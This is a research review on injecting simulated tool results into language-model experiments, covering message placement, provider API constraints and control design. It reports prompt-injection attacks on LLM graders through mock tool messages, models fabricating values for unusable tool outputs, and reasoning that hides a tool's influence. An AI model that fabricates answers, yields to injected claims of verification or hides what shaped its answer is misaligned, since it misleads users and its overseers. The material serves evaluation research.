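Even strong models make mistakes at this. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models a tool call, the tool's code and the data it would act on, and asked them to predict the reply and any changes to the data. On 100 calls that changed nothing, the predicted replies exactly matched the real ones 66% to 84% of the time. Some mismatches were trivial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls because it gave the error message without the surrounding structure. Changes to the data were much harder to predict. On calls that changed three to six values, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 76.5%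 of the replies right but only 8.5% of the updated data. Errors in the updated data matter little when only one result is injected but a great deal in a series, because later results have to agree with earlier ones.

Model-written errors can also be too vague. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a baseline simulator produced generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. *Gecko* (2026) tested whether a model acting as judge could tell from simulated outputs if another model had completed its task. The judge recognised 91.3% of the successes and 87.5% of the failures. With real outputs, it recognised more of the successes and the same share of the failures.

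Leakage depends largely on what the simulator, the model that writes the tool result, receives. In *PhGPO* (2026), it gets the user's request and the task along with the call, so it could easily answer the request in the tool result. The simulator in *Seer* (2026) gets only the call and an instruction for that tool, which is safer. Either way, the experimenter can generate the text once, correct it and use the same version in every run. The experimenter can also check the text against a real output for format, verifiable facts, consistency with earlier results and completeness, which are criteria from the grading instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

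### A wrong output

A deliberately wrong result tests whether the model can resist or at least question what a tool returns. In the example above, the experimenter could swap the two registration years. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists three reasons why a real tool might contradict a model's memory: the tool's data are out of date, the data are wrong, or the model used the tool incorrectly. To be realistic, a wrong result should look as if it had one of these causes.

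Varlamov and colleagues found that when a model's own guess had been right and the supplied result was wrong, the four instruction-trained models kept the right answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases. Deferring to the tool may have been reasonable, because the models had been made to guess even when unsure, and a tool that looks up facts is usually more reliable than a small model's memory.

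A test should include both correct and wrong results, because one with only wrong results would reward a model for distrusting every tool. Varlamov and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of when to follow the tool and when not to. The model then kept its correct answers 53.4% of the time when the tool was wrong, up from 10.9%, but followed correct results only 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%.

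A model can also recognize a wrong result because it is absurd. Varlamov and colleagues chose wrong answers of the same type as the right ones and rejected any that Wikidata, a public database of facts, listed as a valid alternative. In blind audits, reviewers still rejected about 12% of the automatically generated wrong answers, against a target of 3%, so two people checked every question. When wrong results are inserted partway through a long run, another question is whether the model recovers.

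### An unusable output

An unusable result contains no answer, so the right response is to report that the tool failed. Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 items covering eight types of tool failure in 16 fictional systems, such as banking, stock control and medical records. They invented every name and value so that models could not answer from memory. The software forced the model to call a tool on the first turn and allowed it to retry on the next two, but retrying never helped.

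In 336 items, the question asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model could truthfully refuse on those grounds. Sethi and colleagues left these out of the main analysis, which covers the remaining 688. Another model sorted the responses under four labels. Suppose the user asks for a bank balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" with the status "ok":

- An honest report says that the service returned an unreadable value.
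- An unfaithful refusal says that the model cannot access account balances, which is false because the tool exists to do exactly that.
- A hedged response passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication gives an invented balance, such as $4,182.30, or passes on "#Zx!!" without a warning.

Unfaithful refusals and fabrications count as dishonest. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was dishonest in 14.10% of its responses when the prompt told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and in 10.17% without that instruction. Nearly all the dishonest responses were fabrications. Under the first prompt, the rates for the eight types of failure, with 86 items each, were:

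| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model did worst when the injected result contained something other than a value where the value should have been. An explicit error status makes the right response obvious, so a test with only such errors will make a model look more honest than it is.

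Sethi and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. Telling the model to rely on the tool's value increased fabrication in all three, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The labels are uncertain because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same family as the main model, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30 responses.

Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest responses from 97 of the 688 to 6, or 0.87%, by requiring a status line before each answer. The line reads "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and the model must choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value. Two other instructions told the model to check the result but gave it no set way to report a failure. With those, 4.51% and 6.54% of responses were dishonest, so having an approved alternative to answering seems to matter. But every result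 in the experiment was unusable, so the experiment cannot show whether the status-line instruction also makes a model reject good results.

Sethi and colleagues warn against directly comparing their two ways of running the test. Most conditions used a live loop, in which the model made its own call and could try again. Some used a single-turn replay, in which the model received a saved conversation and replied once. The highest dishonest rate, 24.67%, came from a replay that used the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The prompt may therefore not explain all of the difference from 14.10%. The order of the two weaker instructions also changed between the live loop and the replay. An injected result is closer to the replay, because the model receives a finished call instead of making one, so scores from injected results may differ from live-loop scores even when the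 result text is identical.

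## Placing the result in the conversation

The experimenter can put the result in the user message, in the system message (which holds the developer's standing instructions) or in a tool message that answers an invented call. The same words may have different effects in each place, because developers train models to treat these roles differently. Changing the role also usually changes the text's position and what surrounds it.

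### One question in three forms

The table shows the question about Canadian dollars in each form. The model receives the messages in order from left to right.

| Placement | System message | User message | Assistant message | Tool message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User text | Answer the user's question. | How many Danish kroner will 400 Canadian dollars buy today? Today's rate: 1 CAD = 4.65 DKK | None | None |
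| System text | Answer the user's question. Today's rate: 1 CAD = 4.65 DKK | How many Danish kroner will 400 Canadian dollars buy today? | None | None |
| Invented call | Answer the user's question. | How many Danish kroner will 400 Canadian dollars buy today? | Call to exchange_rate, from CAD to DKK, with the identifier call_1 | Today's rate: 1 CAD = 4.65 DKK (in reply to call_1) |

The tool in the earlier example returned only the number 4.65. That would make sense in the tool message, because the call names the two currencies, but it would mean little in the other two places. A fair comparison of placements needs a result that makes sense on its own. Even then the placements differ, because the invented call shows the model which currencies matter, and the rate comes before the question in the system placement but after it in the others.

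The third form varies by provider. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, has a separate tool role, as in the table. Its newer one, Responses, uses a "function call" item and an "output" item instead, and GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through Responses. On Claude and Gemini, a "tool message" is a user message with a labelled part that holds the result, as the examples in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* and Google's *Thought signatures* show.

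With an open model, a chat template turns the list of messages into one string of text, and the template may not allow every role or message order. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) could not test a tool message on Gemma 3 because the model has no tool role. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had to drop one layout for Qwen 3.5 because the model's template rejects a system message that doesn't come first.

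### What the providers' software accepts

An invented call and its result have to match. On OpenAI's models, the output must repeat the identifier of the call it answers. Anthropic requires the next message to contain one result for every call, before any other text, so an experimenter who writes "Here are the results:" first gets an error. If the model appears to have made several calls at once, Google requires all the calls to come before any of the results and rejects a list that alternates between them.

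Reasoning models add a harder requirement. The provider returns an encrypted record of the reasoning that led to a call, and the application must send that record back with the tool's output, but an invented call has no such record.

A developer described this problem on Google's forum in *Preemptive tool calling on gemini 3*. The developer's application ran tools that the model was sure to need and inserted the calls and results before the model answered, which saved time and money. Sometimes it also inserted invented reasoning so that a call the model had not made would not confuse it. This worked on Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 3 rejected the requests.

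The developer saw problems with every other placement. Text in the user message would go out of date if a later tool call changed the underlying data. A new user message might make the model stop working on the original request. A system message would give ordinary data the same authority as the developer's instructions.

Google "strongly" discourages custom calls but allows an application to send them by filling the signature field with one of two fixed dummy strings, which turn off the check. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* calls this a last resort because it harms the model's performance. A low given-result score on Gemini 3 may therefore partly reflect the missing reasoning. An experimenter could estimate that effect by sending the model's own calls back twice, once with the true signature and once with a dummy.

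Another option is to move the invented call earlier in the conversation. Google checks signatures only on calls made since the last user message that contains ordinary text. If the call and its result come first and the question follows in a new user message, the call needs no signature. The test then measures something slightly different, since the model has to use a result from an earlier exchange.

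Claude's current models place fewer restrictions on invented calls. They use adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether and how deeply to reason, and Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a turn in this mode need not start with reasoning. The older manual mode requires the latest assistant turn to start with reasoning, so an invented call without reasoning before it doesn't meet the requirement.

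If the earlier conversation is incompatible with thinking, Anthropic's software may turn thinking off without reporting an error. As with forced calls, a comparison with free choice would then include the effect of thinking. Anthropic advises checking whether the response contains a thinking block. One missing block is weak evidence that the software turned thinking off, because an adaptive model also skips thinking on simple questions. A large difference between conditions in the share of replies with thinking would suggest the problem more strongly.

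The newest Claude models also tie each block of reasoning to everything that came before it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a change to the system message, the tools or any earlier message invalidates the later blocks, and the software either returns an error or drops them. An experimenter can therefore keep the existing reasoning valid by adding an invented call at the end of the conversation rather than in the middle. Anthropic similarly advises placing a turn from another company's model at the end, as text and tool calls.

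Some of these models also reject prefilling, where the application writes the beginning of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists this restriction for Claude Fable 5.1. The restriction shouldn't block an invented call, because the message list ends with the user message containing the result, not an unfinished reply.

If a reasoning model returns reasoning with a tool call, OpenAI requires the application to pass that reasoning back with the tool's output. An invented call has no reasoning to pass back, so the rule matters mainly to an experimenter who copies a real call from a recording and must copy its reasoning too.

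Plain text in the user message needs no identifier or signature, so it is the only placement that works the same way on nearly every model. This makes it attractive for comparisons across providers.

### What an invented call implies about the model

A tool call in an assistant message implies that the model decided it needed a tool, chose this one and wrote the arguments. That is false for a model that would have answered from memory. Such a model might treat the call as a sign that its memory is not good enough for the question, and rely on the result more than it otherwise would. A call that differs from the one the model would have written might also disrupt its response.

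Whether this matters depends partly on whether models distinguish their own messages from those written by others. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 open models from 14 developers by placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message and comparing the models' internal activity and answers. It used 150 texts, half to fit its measures and half to test them.

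In 13 models, the internal activity for the assistant version was distinct from the activity for the other two. Seven of those 13 also identified the assistant message as their own when asked who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. None of the 12 models without the internal difference identified their own messages.

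These models recognised the text in the assistant message as theirs even when they had not written it. They were relying on the label, so they would probably accept an invented call as theirs too. However, Li and colleagues tested ordinary messages, not tool calls, and the results depended on the layout. In the main test, the message opened the conversation. When it instead answered a user's request, as an invented call does, five of 17 models recognised it as theirs, including two that were not among the original seven.

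Li and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity. In six of the models that recognised their own messages, they found the few directions in which the activity differed most between the assistant and user versions of a message. They then replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. The rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less. The same kind of edit changed how some models played a guessing game in which their part depended on who had written an earlier message. It did not damage answers unrelated to authorship. The models correctly gave the last number in the message or the product of two unrelated numbers at least 93% of the time in every role, with or without the edit.

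That is mildly reassuring for a test of exploitation. A model can read a number equally well no matter who seems to have supplied it, but the apparent author may still affect how the model acts on it. An experimenter can keep the implied history plausible by copying the wording of a call that the same model made for the same question in the forced-call condition.

### A claim the model cannot check

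In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) ran three studies on Claude Opus 5 with invented tool calls. Each conversation included a request for the colour code of a made-up item. The model could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or reply ABSTAIN if the context didn't give it enough information. In the main trials, one message stated the wrong code and the correct one appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model had no way to find the error.

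| Study | Where the wrong code appeared | Wrong code given |
|---|---|---|
| First (9 August) | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| First | Earlier assistant message | 0 of 22 |
| First | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
| Second (13 August) | Earlier assistant message | 0 of 24 |
| Second | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| Third (14 August) | Tool result | 57 of 60 |
| Third | Plain text in the same user message | 60 of 60 |

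The first two studies may not show that a claim gains authority when it arrives as a tool result, because they compared the tool result with a statement by the assistant that the model never relied on. Even when that statement contained the right code, the model gave 0 correct answers out of 12, compared with 11 out of 12 when a tool result contained the right code. The opening message had also told the model to retrieve a particular record, which the tool result resembled and the assistant's statement did not.

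In the third study, Bronder made the competition fairer. The first message announced two records and told the model to inspect both. One record then arrived as a tool result and the other as plain text in the same user message, both with the same fields. The model adopted the wrong code nearly every time from either place, so it did not need the tool format to accept a record. With both rates so close to 100%, the study could hardly have detected an advantage for the tool result, so it doesn't show that the two placements are equivalent. Anthropic's rules also required the tool result to come first, so Bronder could not vary its role and position separately.

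The studies are small and cover one task on one model. The rate for tool results halved between 9 and 13 August, although Bronder sent requests of the same form to the same named model. Chance may explain the drop, since two tests chosen after the fact gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.021. Experimenters should still run all the placements in the same period, in mixed order, so that a change in the provider's system isn't mistaken for an effect of the role.

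The other warning is that if an experimenter injects a result but leaves a working tool available, the test may measure how often the model checks the result rather than how it uses that result. In a separate run, Bronder gave Opus 5 a reliable tool for checking the code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and always ended with the right answer.

### A claim that competes with the model's own answer

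Most questions are less artificial, and the model already favours some answers before it receives a result. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe how a supplied answer changes those preferences. Write *q*(*y*) for the probability that the model gives to answer *y* before the evidence, and *p*(*y*) for the probability afterwards. Their formula is:

*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^*w* × exp(*φ*(*y*))

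The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent *w* is the weight the model keeps on its earlier preferences. The term *φ* is the push the evidence gives to the answer it proposes, and it is zero for every other answer. A reasoner who followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would have a *w* of 1.

In one of the paper's examples, a calculator wrongly returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose that without the calculator, the model assigns 127 a probability 90 times that of 137. The calculator's result then has to overcome odds of 90 to 1 if *w* is 1, about 19 to 1 (90 to the power of 0.65) if *w* is 0.65, and about 2.5 to 1 if *w* is 0.20.

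Those two weights are the ends of the range that Kawada and Kellis measured in nine models on arithmetic. All nine gave their earlier preferences less weight than Bayes' rule requires. That weight was lower when a value came as a tool observation than when a user stated the same value. If the push toward the new value is equal in both cases, a wrong value from a tool will displace a correct answer more easily than one from a user.

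A model may adopt a wrong value that it is able to reject. Kawada and Kellis ran separate trials on the same items, asking models either to judge a proposed answer or to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers that they correctly rejected when asked to judge them. Repeating a wrong tool result therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge to question it, whichever role the result arrived in.

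Chen and colleagues started with a wrong step in the model's own recorded reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to audit its work for errors. In the other conditions, they repeated the same claim in a user message, a calculator's tool message or a "memory" block in the system message before giving the same instruction. They counted how often the model named the claim and rejected it.

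There were 30 trials in each condition. The table converts the percentages for six of the twelve combinations of model and task into counts.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated in user message | Repeated in tool message | Repeated in system memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 12 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 16 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 5 | 13 | 13 | 21 |
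| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 18 | 1 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logic | 0 | 24 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 28 | 8 | 23 |

The three outside roles were practically interchangeable for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but not for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama rejected the wrong sum 18 times in a user message and 26 times in system memory, but only once in a tool message. An experimenter who tested Llama only with tool messages might conclude that it can't detect the error at all.

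The claim appears once in the first column's condition and twice in the others, so comparing the first column with the rest does not isolate the effect of role. The repeated copy is also closer to the audit instruction and stands by itself. In follow-up tests on Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues put the claim in brackets or behind a tag without changing its role, and attribute part of the improvement to this separation and part to the role. The other three columns are easier to compare with one another because each contains one extra copy.

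Explicit rejection is also a narrower measure than a correct answer. Models that did not mention the wrong step often still reached the right answer, so the change of role did not improve final accuracy. By default, models adopted a wrong claim from an outside role in at most 3.3% of cases, but a single instruction to trust the claim without checking removed this resistance.

### What the model says about using the result

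Experimenters can read a model's reasoning to check whether it used an injected result, but this works less well for tool results than for user messages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, compared the two using 5,000 prompts with a hint about the user's preferences and 100 without one. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a hint from a source such as an email chain, a profile or the user's browsing history suggests that the user is liberal or conservative.

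Gema and colleagues put the same hint, word for word, either in the user message or in the reply to an invented tool call. They tested 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and another model judged the answers and the reasoning separately.

Averaged over the models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the hint in every condition. Among these answers, Gema and colleagues measured the share whose reasoning stated a decision to suit the user's preference. That share was higher for user messages in all 15 models, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B).

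A related gap is the difference between tool results and user messages in how often answers followed the hint without any stated decision to do so. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them. In some cases, this was mainly because such answers became more common with user messages, not because they became rarer with tool results.

A tool result can therefore change an answer with little sign of it in the reasoning. Comparing answers with and without the information is a safer way to detect its influence than reading the reasoning. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tool role, because the tool version also contains the invented call, which may make using the user's profile seem like an ordinary step that needs no comment.

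### Results that contain instructions

Some injected results contain instructions as well as facts, such as a configuration file that specifies how to name a field. Providers often train models to follow a hierarchy in which system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool results. If models followed this hierarchy strictly, an instruction would carry less weight when the experimenter placed it in a user message than in a system message, and the least weight in a tool result.

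Laddha and colleagues tested this with 1,080 scenarios in which up to five instructions conflicted. In one scenario, instructions from five different sources each require a different style for a field name, and one of those sources is the output of a tool call already in the transcript. They scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models and ran the Qwen models both with and without thinking.

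When a user's instruction conflicted with one in a tool result, the models tended to follow the user's. With thinking off, the user's instruction was the one followed in 61% of the replies that followed either instruction for Qwen3-8B, and 76% for Qwen3.5-27B. This fits the hierarchy, but the results for the system role do not. On tasks about which tool to use or where to write a file, a policy took precedence less often when it was placed first in the system message than when the same labelled text was placed first as a user message. The difference appeared in all 26 combinations of model and thinking mode and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. For the gpt-oss models, which have a separate developer role, the policy went there instead of in the system message.

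Position also had a large effect. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both instructions were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. Moving a result from the user message to a tool message may therefore change the outcome just by putting it in a separate message.

If models did treat tool results as the least authoritative text, a tool message would be a good place for untrusted material. Anthropic recommends this placement for a file that the user would not expect Claude to trust. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* tested whether this placement protects a model that grades answers. The experimenters used an automated search to look for text that would trick the grader into giving a good mark, and placed that text either in an ordinary message or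 in the reply to an invented tool call.

Putting the text in a tool message did not broadly protect the seven models across the three grading tasks. It usually made attacks more successful on school mathematics, where the grader only judged whether an answer was correct. Results were mixed on the other two tasks, scoring a reply and choosing between two replies. For GPT-5.4 on the mathematics task, a quarter of the attack searches found text that succeeded at least 97% of the time in a tool message. The 97% figure dropped to 86% with a warning not to trust the tool's text, and to zero when the text was in a user message and the system message contained a similar warning.

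Many of the successful attacks claimed that some process had already verified the answer. The study's explanation, that models learn to believe tool results because tools are usually right in training, is plausible. It may not hold at every setting, because GPT-5.4-mini no longer did worse with tool messages when it reasoned at medium effort.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating authority to give instructions and authority on facts as the same thing. A calculator's output shouldn't count as an order to the model, but it is a very good source for a sum. The hierarchy concerns instructions, and in Laddha and colleagues' tests models followed the user's instructions over the tool's. None of these experiments shows that models generally discount a factual claim because it came from a tool. Kawada and Kellis found that models were more willing to abandon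 their own preferences for a tool's value than for a user's. The attacks on graders fall between the two kinds of authority, since "this answer has passed verification" is a statement of fact that works like an order.

Bronder's third study seems to contradict Kawada and Kellis, because plain text did as well as the tool result. Kawada and Kellis's formula suggests why. If the model assigns AMBER, ORCHID and SABLE equal probability beforehand, the weight *w* has no effect on the odds between them, since equal numbers remain equal when raised to the same power. A tool's advantage in overcoming prior beliefs would therefore be unlikely to appear on a question where the model had none. It could appear with exchange rates, because the model may have memorized an old one.

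Adoption rates also range from at most 3.3% in Chen and colleagues' tests to 100% in Bronder's last study. Chen and colleagues used arithmetic and logic that the model could check, and they told it to check. Bronder's model always checked the code when it could, but it could not do so in the case that produced the 100% rate. These task differences are much larger than most of the differences between roles, so a finding about placement on one kind of question may not apply to another.

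The evidence on assistant messages is more consistent than it first appears. Opus 5 never relied on a code that an earlier assistant message had stated without support. Chen and colleagues' models seldom objected to an error in their own reasoning, but they often ignored it and found the right answer, so the lack of an objection doesn't necessarily mean they accepted the error. Writing an injected result as something the assistant has already said is therefore a poor choice, because the model may ignore it without comment.

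### Choosing a placement

An experimenter who wants to learn how a model would use a result after a successful call should invent the call and put the result in a tool message. This comes closest to normal use and preserves any tendency the model has to trust or distrust tools. The invented call should resemble one the model would make, and the experimenter should confirm that the model reasons roughly as often after it as after its own calls.

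Putting the result in the user message works for the simpler question of whether the information is enough for the model to answer, which is how Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it with Phi-4. It is also the best substitute on models that reject invented calls or have no tool role. But it can make a model look better or worse at using tool output than it is. Llama, for example, had one rejection when the result was in a tool message and 18 when it was in a user message.

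The system message is a suitable place mainly for facts that the finished product would put there, such as today's date or the customer's account type. Putting an ordinary tool result there changes several things at once: the result's authority, its position and often the length of the standing instructions.

Testing a sample of questions with the result placed first in user text and then in a tool message takes little effort and can narrow down the cause of a failure. If the model answers correctly with the user text but not with the tool message, it can use the information, and the problem lies in the format, the role or the invented call. If it fails with both, the result may be insufficient or the reasoning too hard.

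An experimenter must match more than the wording to attribute a difference to the message role itself. In both versions, the result should come after the question and in its own message, as far as the provider allows. The instructions should mention the result in both versions or in neither. Each placement also needs its own no-information control, because an empty tool message and an empty user message may have different effects.

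## Checking that the information, and not the extra message, changed the answer

An injected result adds a message as well as information, and the extra message alone can change the answer. The no-information control separates the two effects only if it matches the injected result in everything except the information.

### What a message without information can do

The choice of control can almost double how much the same information appears to help. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions. The model got 59.5% right, and Tran then sent it one of several follow-up messages.

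| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 | 55.5% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| The right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| A plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

Supplying the right answer produced a score 27.5 points higher than asking again and 53 points higher than an empty challenge. Asking again is the fairer control here, because the message with the right answer did not tell the model that it had been wrong. An injected result rarely contains an explicit challenge. But if the experimenter lets the model answer first and then injects a call to a fact-checking tool, the call implies a challenge, so the control should include the same call.

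A hint can also help. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a test in which software attached a general warning to tool results in 57 workflows. In one condition, the warning came with a faulty result, while in the placebo condition, the same warning came with the next sound result instead. The two completion rates differed by only 0.88 percentage points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). Compared with no warnings, attaching the warning to every result raised the completion rate by 14.0 points for one model and 21.1 for the other. The warning therefore seems to have worked mostly as a general reminder to be careful. It also included a list of tools that the model could use to recover, which may account for some of the gain.

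Even meaningless text can raise a model's score. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding dots or counting numbers raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a two-step letter puzzle from 61% to 70%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, which is where an injected result usually goes. A control that puts filler before the question would miss this effect.

### Writing the control

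The control should have the same message role, position, format and length as the injected result, and the same invented call should precede it. The experimenter then has to decide what to write in place of the information. For the question about Danish kroner, the given result is "1 CAD = 4.65 DKK", and these are four possible controls:

| Control | Text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | 1 CAD = n/a DKK | The model invents a rate |
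| Different record | 1 NOK = 0.94 SEK | The model uses the wrong rate |
| Error | Error: request timed out | The model reports the error and doesn't try to answer |
| Padding | Blank spaces or meaningless text | The odd text disrupts the model |

The wording matters. Sethi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often responded dishonestly to a redacted value but never to an error. But a control that uses an error could score too low, because a model that remembers a usable exchange rate may report the timeout instead of giving its best answer. The information would then look more valuable than it is. One remedy is to tell the model, in every condition, that it may answer from its own knowledge if the tool result doesn't help.

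An empty result may also contain information. One of Sethi and colleagues' empty replies reads "Query executed, no rows returned", which a model could reasonably take to mean that the record does not exist. "The value is unavailable" would be more neutral.

The control also has to look real. In early runs for *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026), the stronger models identified the tool outputs as placeholders and stopped working on the task, so the experimenters replaced the placeholders with plausible search snippets, file contents and database rows.

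A control can use a record about something else, which looks real and is easy to match in length. In the colour-code study, Bronder kept the tool result in the control conversations but had it describe a different item. However, the model may use the irrelevant content anyway. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), one control for a mathematics test showed the model solutions to unrelated problems. Of the 192 wrong outputs under this control, 104 matched one of the unrelated answers. The experimenters had sensibly excluded any unrelated answer that was also right for the target problem, but the control still supplied wrong answers to copy.

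Tran found something similar with real search results, using questions that four models had answered wrongly twice. A retrieved sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of these errors, and one without it corrected at most 12%. But sentences without the answer also made the models get up to 70% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. An experimenter who used such sentences as a control would overestimate how much the information helped, because part of the measured gain would come from the control making the models' answers worse.

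Shuffling has the same problem. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) is about a model that plays a user and has to reveal personal facts at the right moment. Its placebo keeps the labels that control each disclosure but shuffles the facts among them, so the total length stays the same. The paper notes that removing the labels withholds information, while shuffling the facts makes it wrong.

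Padding avoids these problems but can cause others. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered general-knowledge questions with 59.1% accuracy when there was no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same length of blank space. Half as much blank space did not cause this drop. The model is small, and most injected results are much shorter than 4,096 tokens, but blank space is a poor way to match the length of a long output.

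A missing value is probably the best main control for a short result, with a different record as a check. If the two controls give similar scores, the choice of control text matters little. If scores are much lower with the different record, the experimenter should count how many wrong answers repeat that record's content.

For longer results, the experimenter can replace only the decisive part. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 150 multiple-choice questions about Bangladeshi law. In one condition, the models received the section that settled the question and four other sections of the same act. The control replaced the decisive section with a fifth irrelevant one. A model got credit for a question only if it chose the right option in all four orders of the options.

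| Model | No law | Five sections, decisive one missing | Five sections, decisive one included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7% | 24.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% | 49.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 58.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 69.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% | 79.3% | 94.0% |

The full set of sections raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score by about 19 points, but the model kept about 11 of those points without the decisive section. Gemma-4-E2B lost its whole gain without that section. A comparison with the bare question would have ranked Qwen3.5-0.8B above Gemma-4-E2B in its use of the law, and the control reverses that order. The control measures the value of the decisive section, and it may understate the value of the legal text as a whole because the remaining sections came from the same act and may have contained real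 clues.

Mahadi and colleagues also had to repair a separate control that was supposed to match the legal text in length. Experimenters should therefore check the length of the finished messages, preferably measured in the tested model's tokens.

### Comparing question by question

A control that leaves the average score unchanged may still have changed many answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. On one, MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. But its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by an average of 4.6 points, and it fell by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Even 10 tokens of invented words had some effect. Letting GPT-5.4 reason a little before answering greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it.

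These figures compare 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it. Some answers would differ by chance even if the text had no effect. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of answers from the runs without the extra text, measured the difference between the groups, and subtracted the average difference from their results.

The same approach works for injected results. The experimenter runs each question several times in both conditions, then counts how many questions the model answers better with the information and how many it answers worse. A single run per condition can give a good estimate of the average effect over many questions, but it is weak evidence of which questions the information helped.

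### Toolformer's filter

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) used an early comparison of this kind to select training data. They had a language model with 6.7 billion parameters insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results helped the model predict the words that came next. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls.

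The filter uses the model's loss, a number that is lower when the model gives the actual next words a higher probability. If *x*₀ is the first token after the call, *x*₁ the second and so on, the loss with some text *z* placed in front is:

*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *z*, earlier text)

The weights *w*ₜ are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens and zero after that, so a call has to help almost immediately. The filter compares two quantities:

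*L*⁺ = *L*(call and result)

*L*⁻ = the lower of *L*(nothing) and *L*(call without its result)

It keeps the call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ is at least a threshold, *τ*.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." The model can insert a calculator call, 400 / 1400, just before "29%", and the calculator returns 0.29. Suppose that the loss is 3.0 with nothing inserted, 1.4 with the call alone and 0.9 with the call and its result. Together, the call and result reduce the loss by 2.1, but the call alone reduces it by 1.6, perhaps because it suggests that a percentage comes next. Adding the result reduces the loss by only another 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 1 rejects the call.

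Because the comparison uses the lower loss, a call has to do better than both alternatives. With a threshold of 1, the result must make the next few tokens about 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted geometric average. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of training examples with question-answering calls from 51,987 to 5,135, and those with calculator calls from 3,680 to 138.

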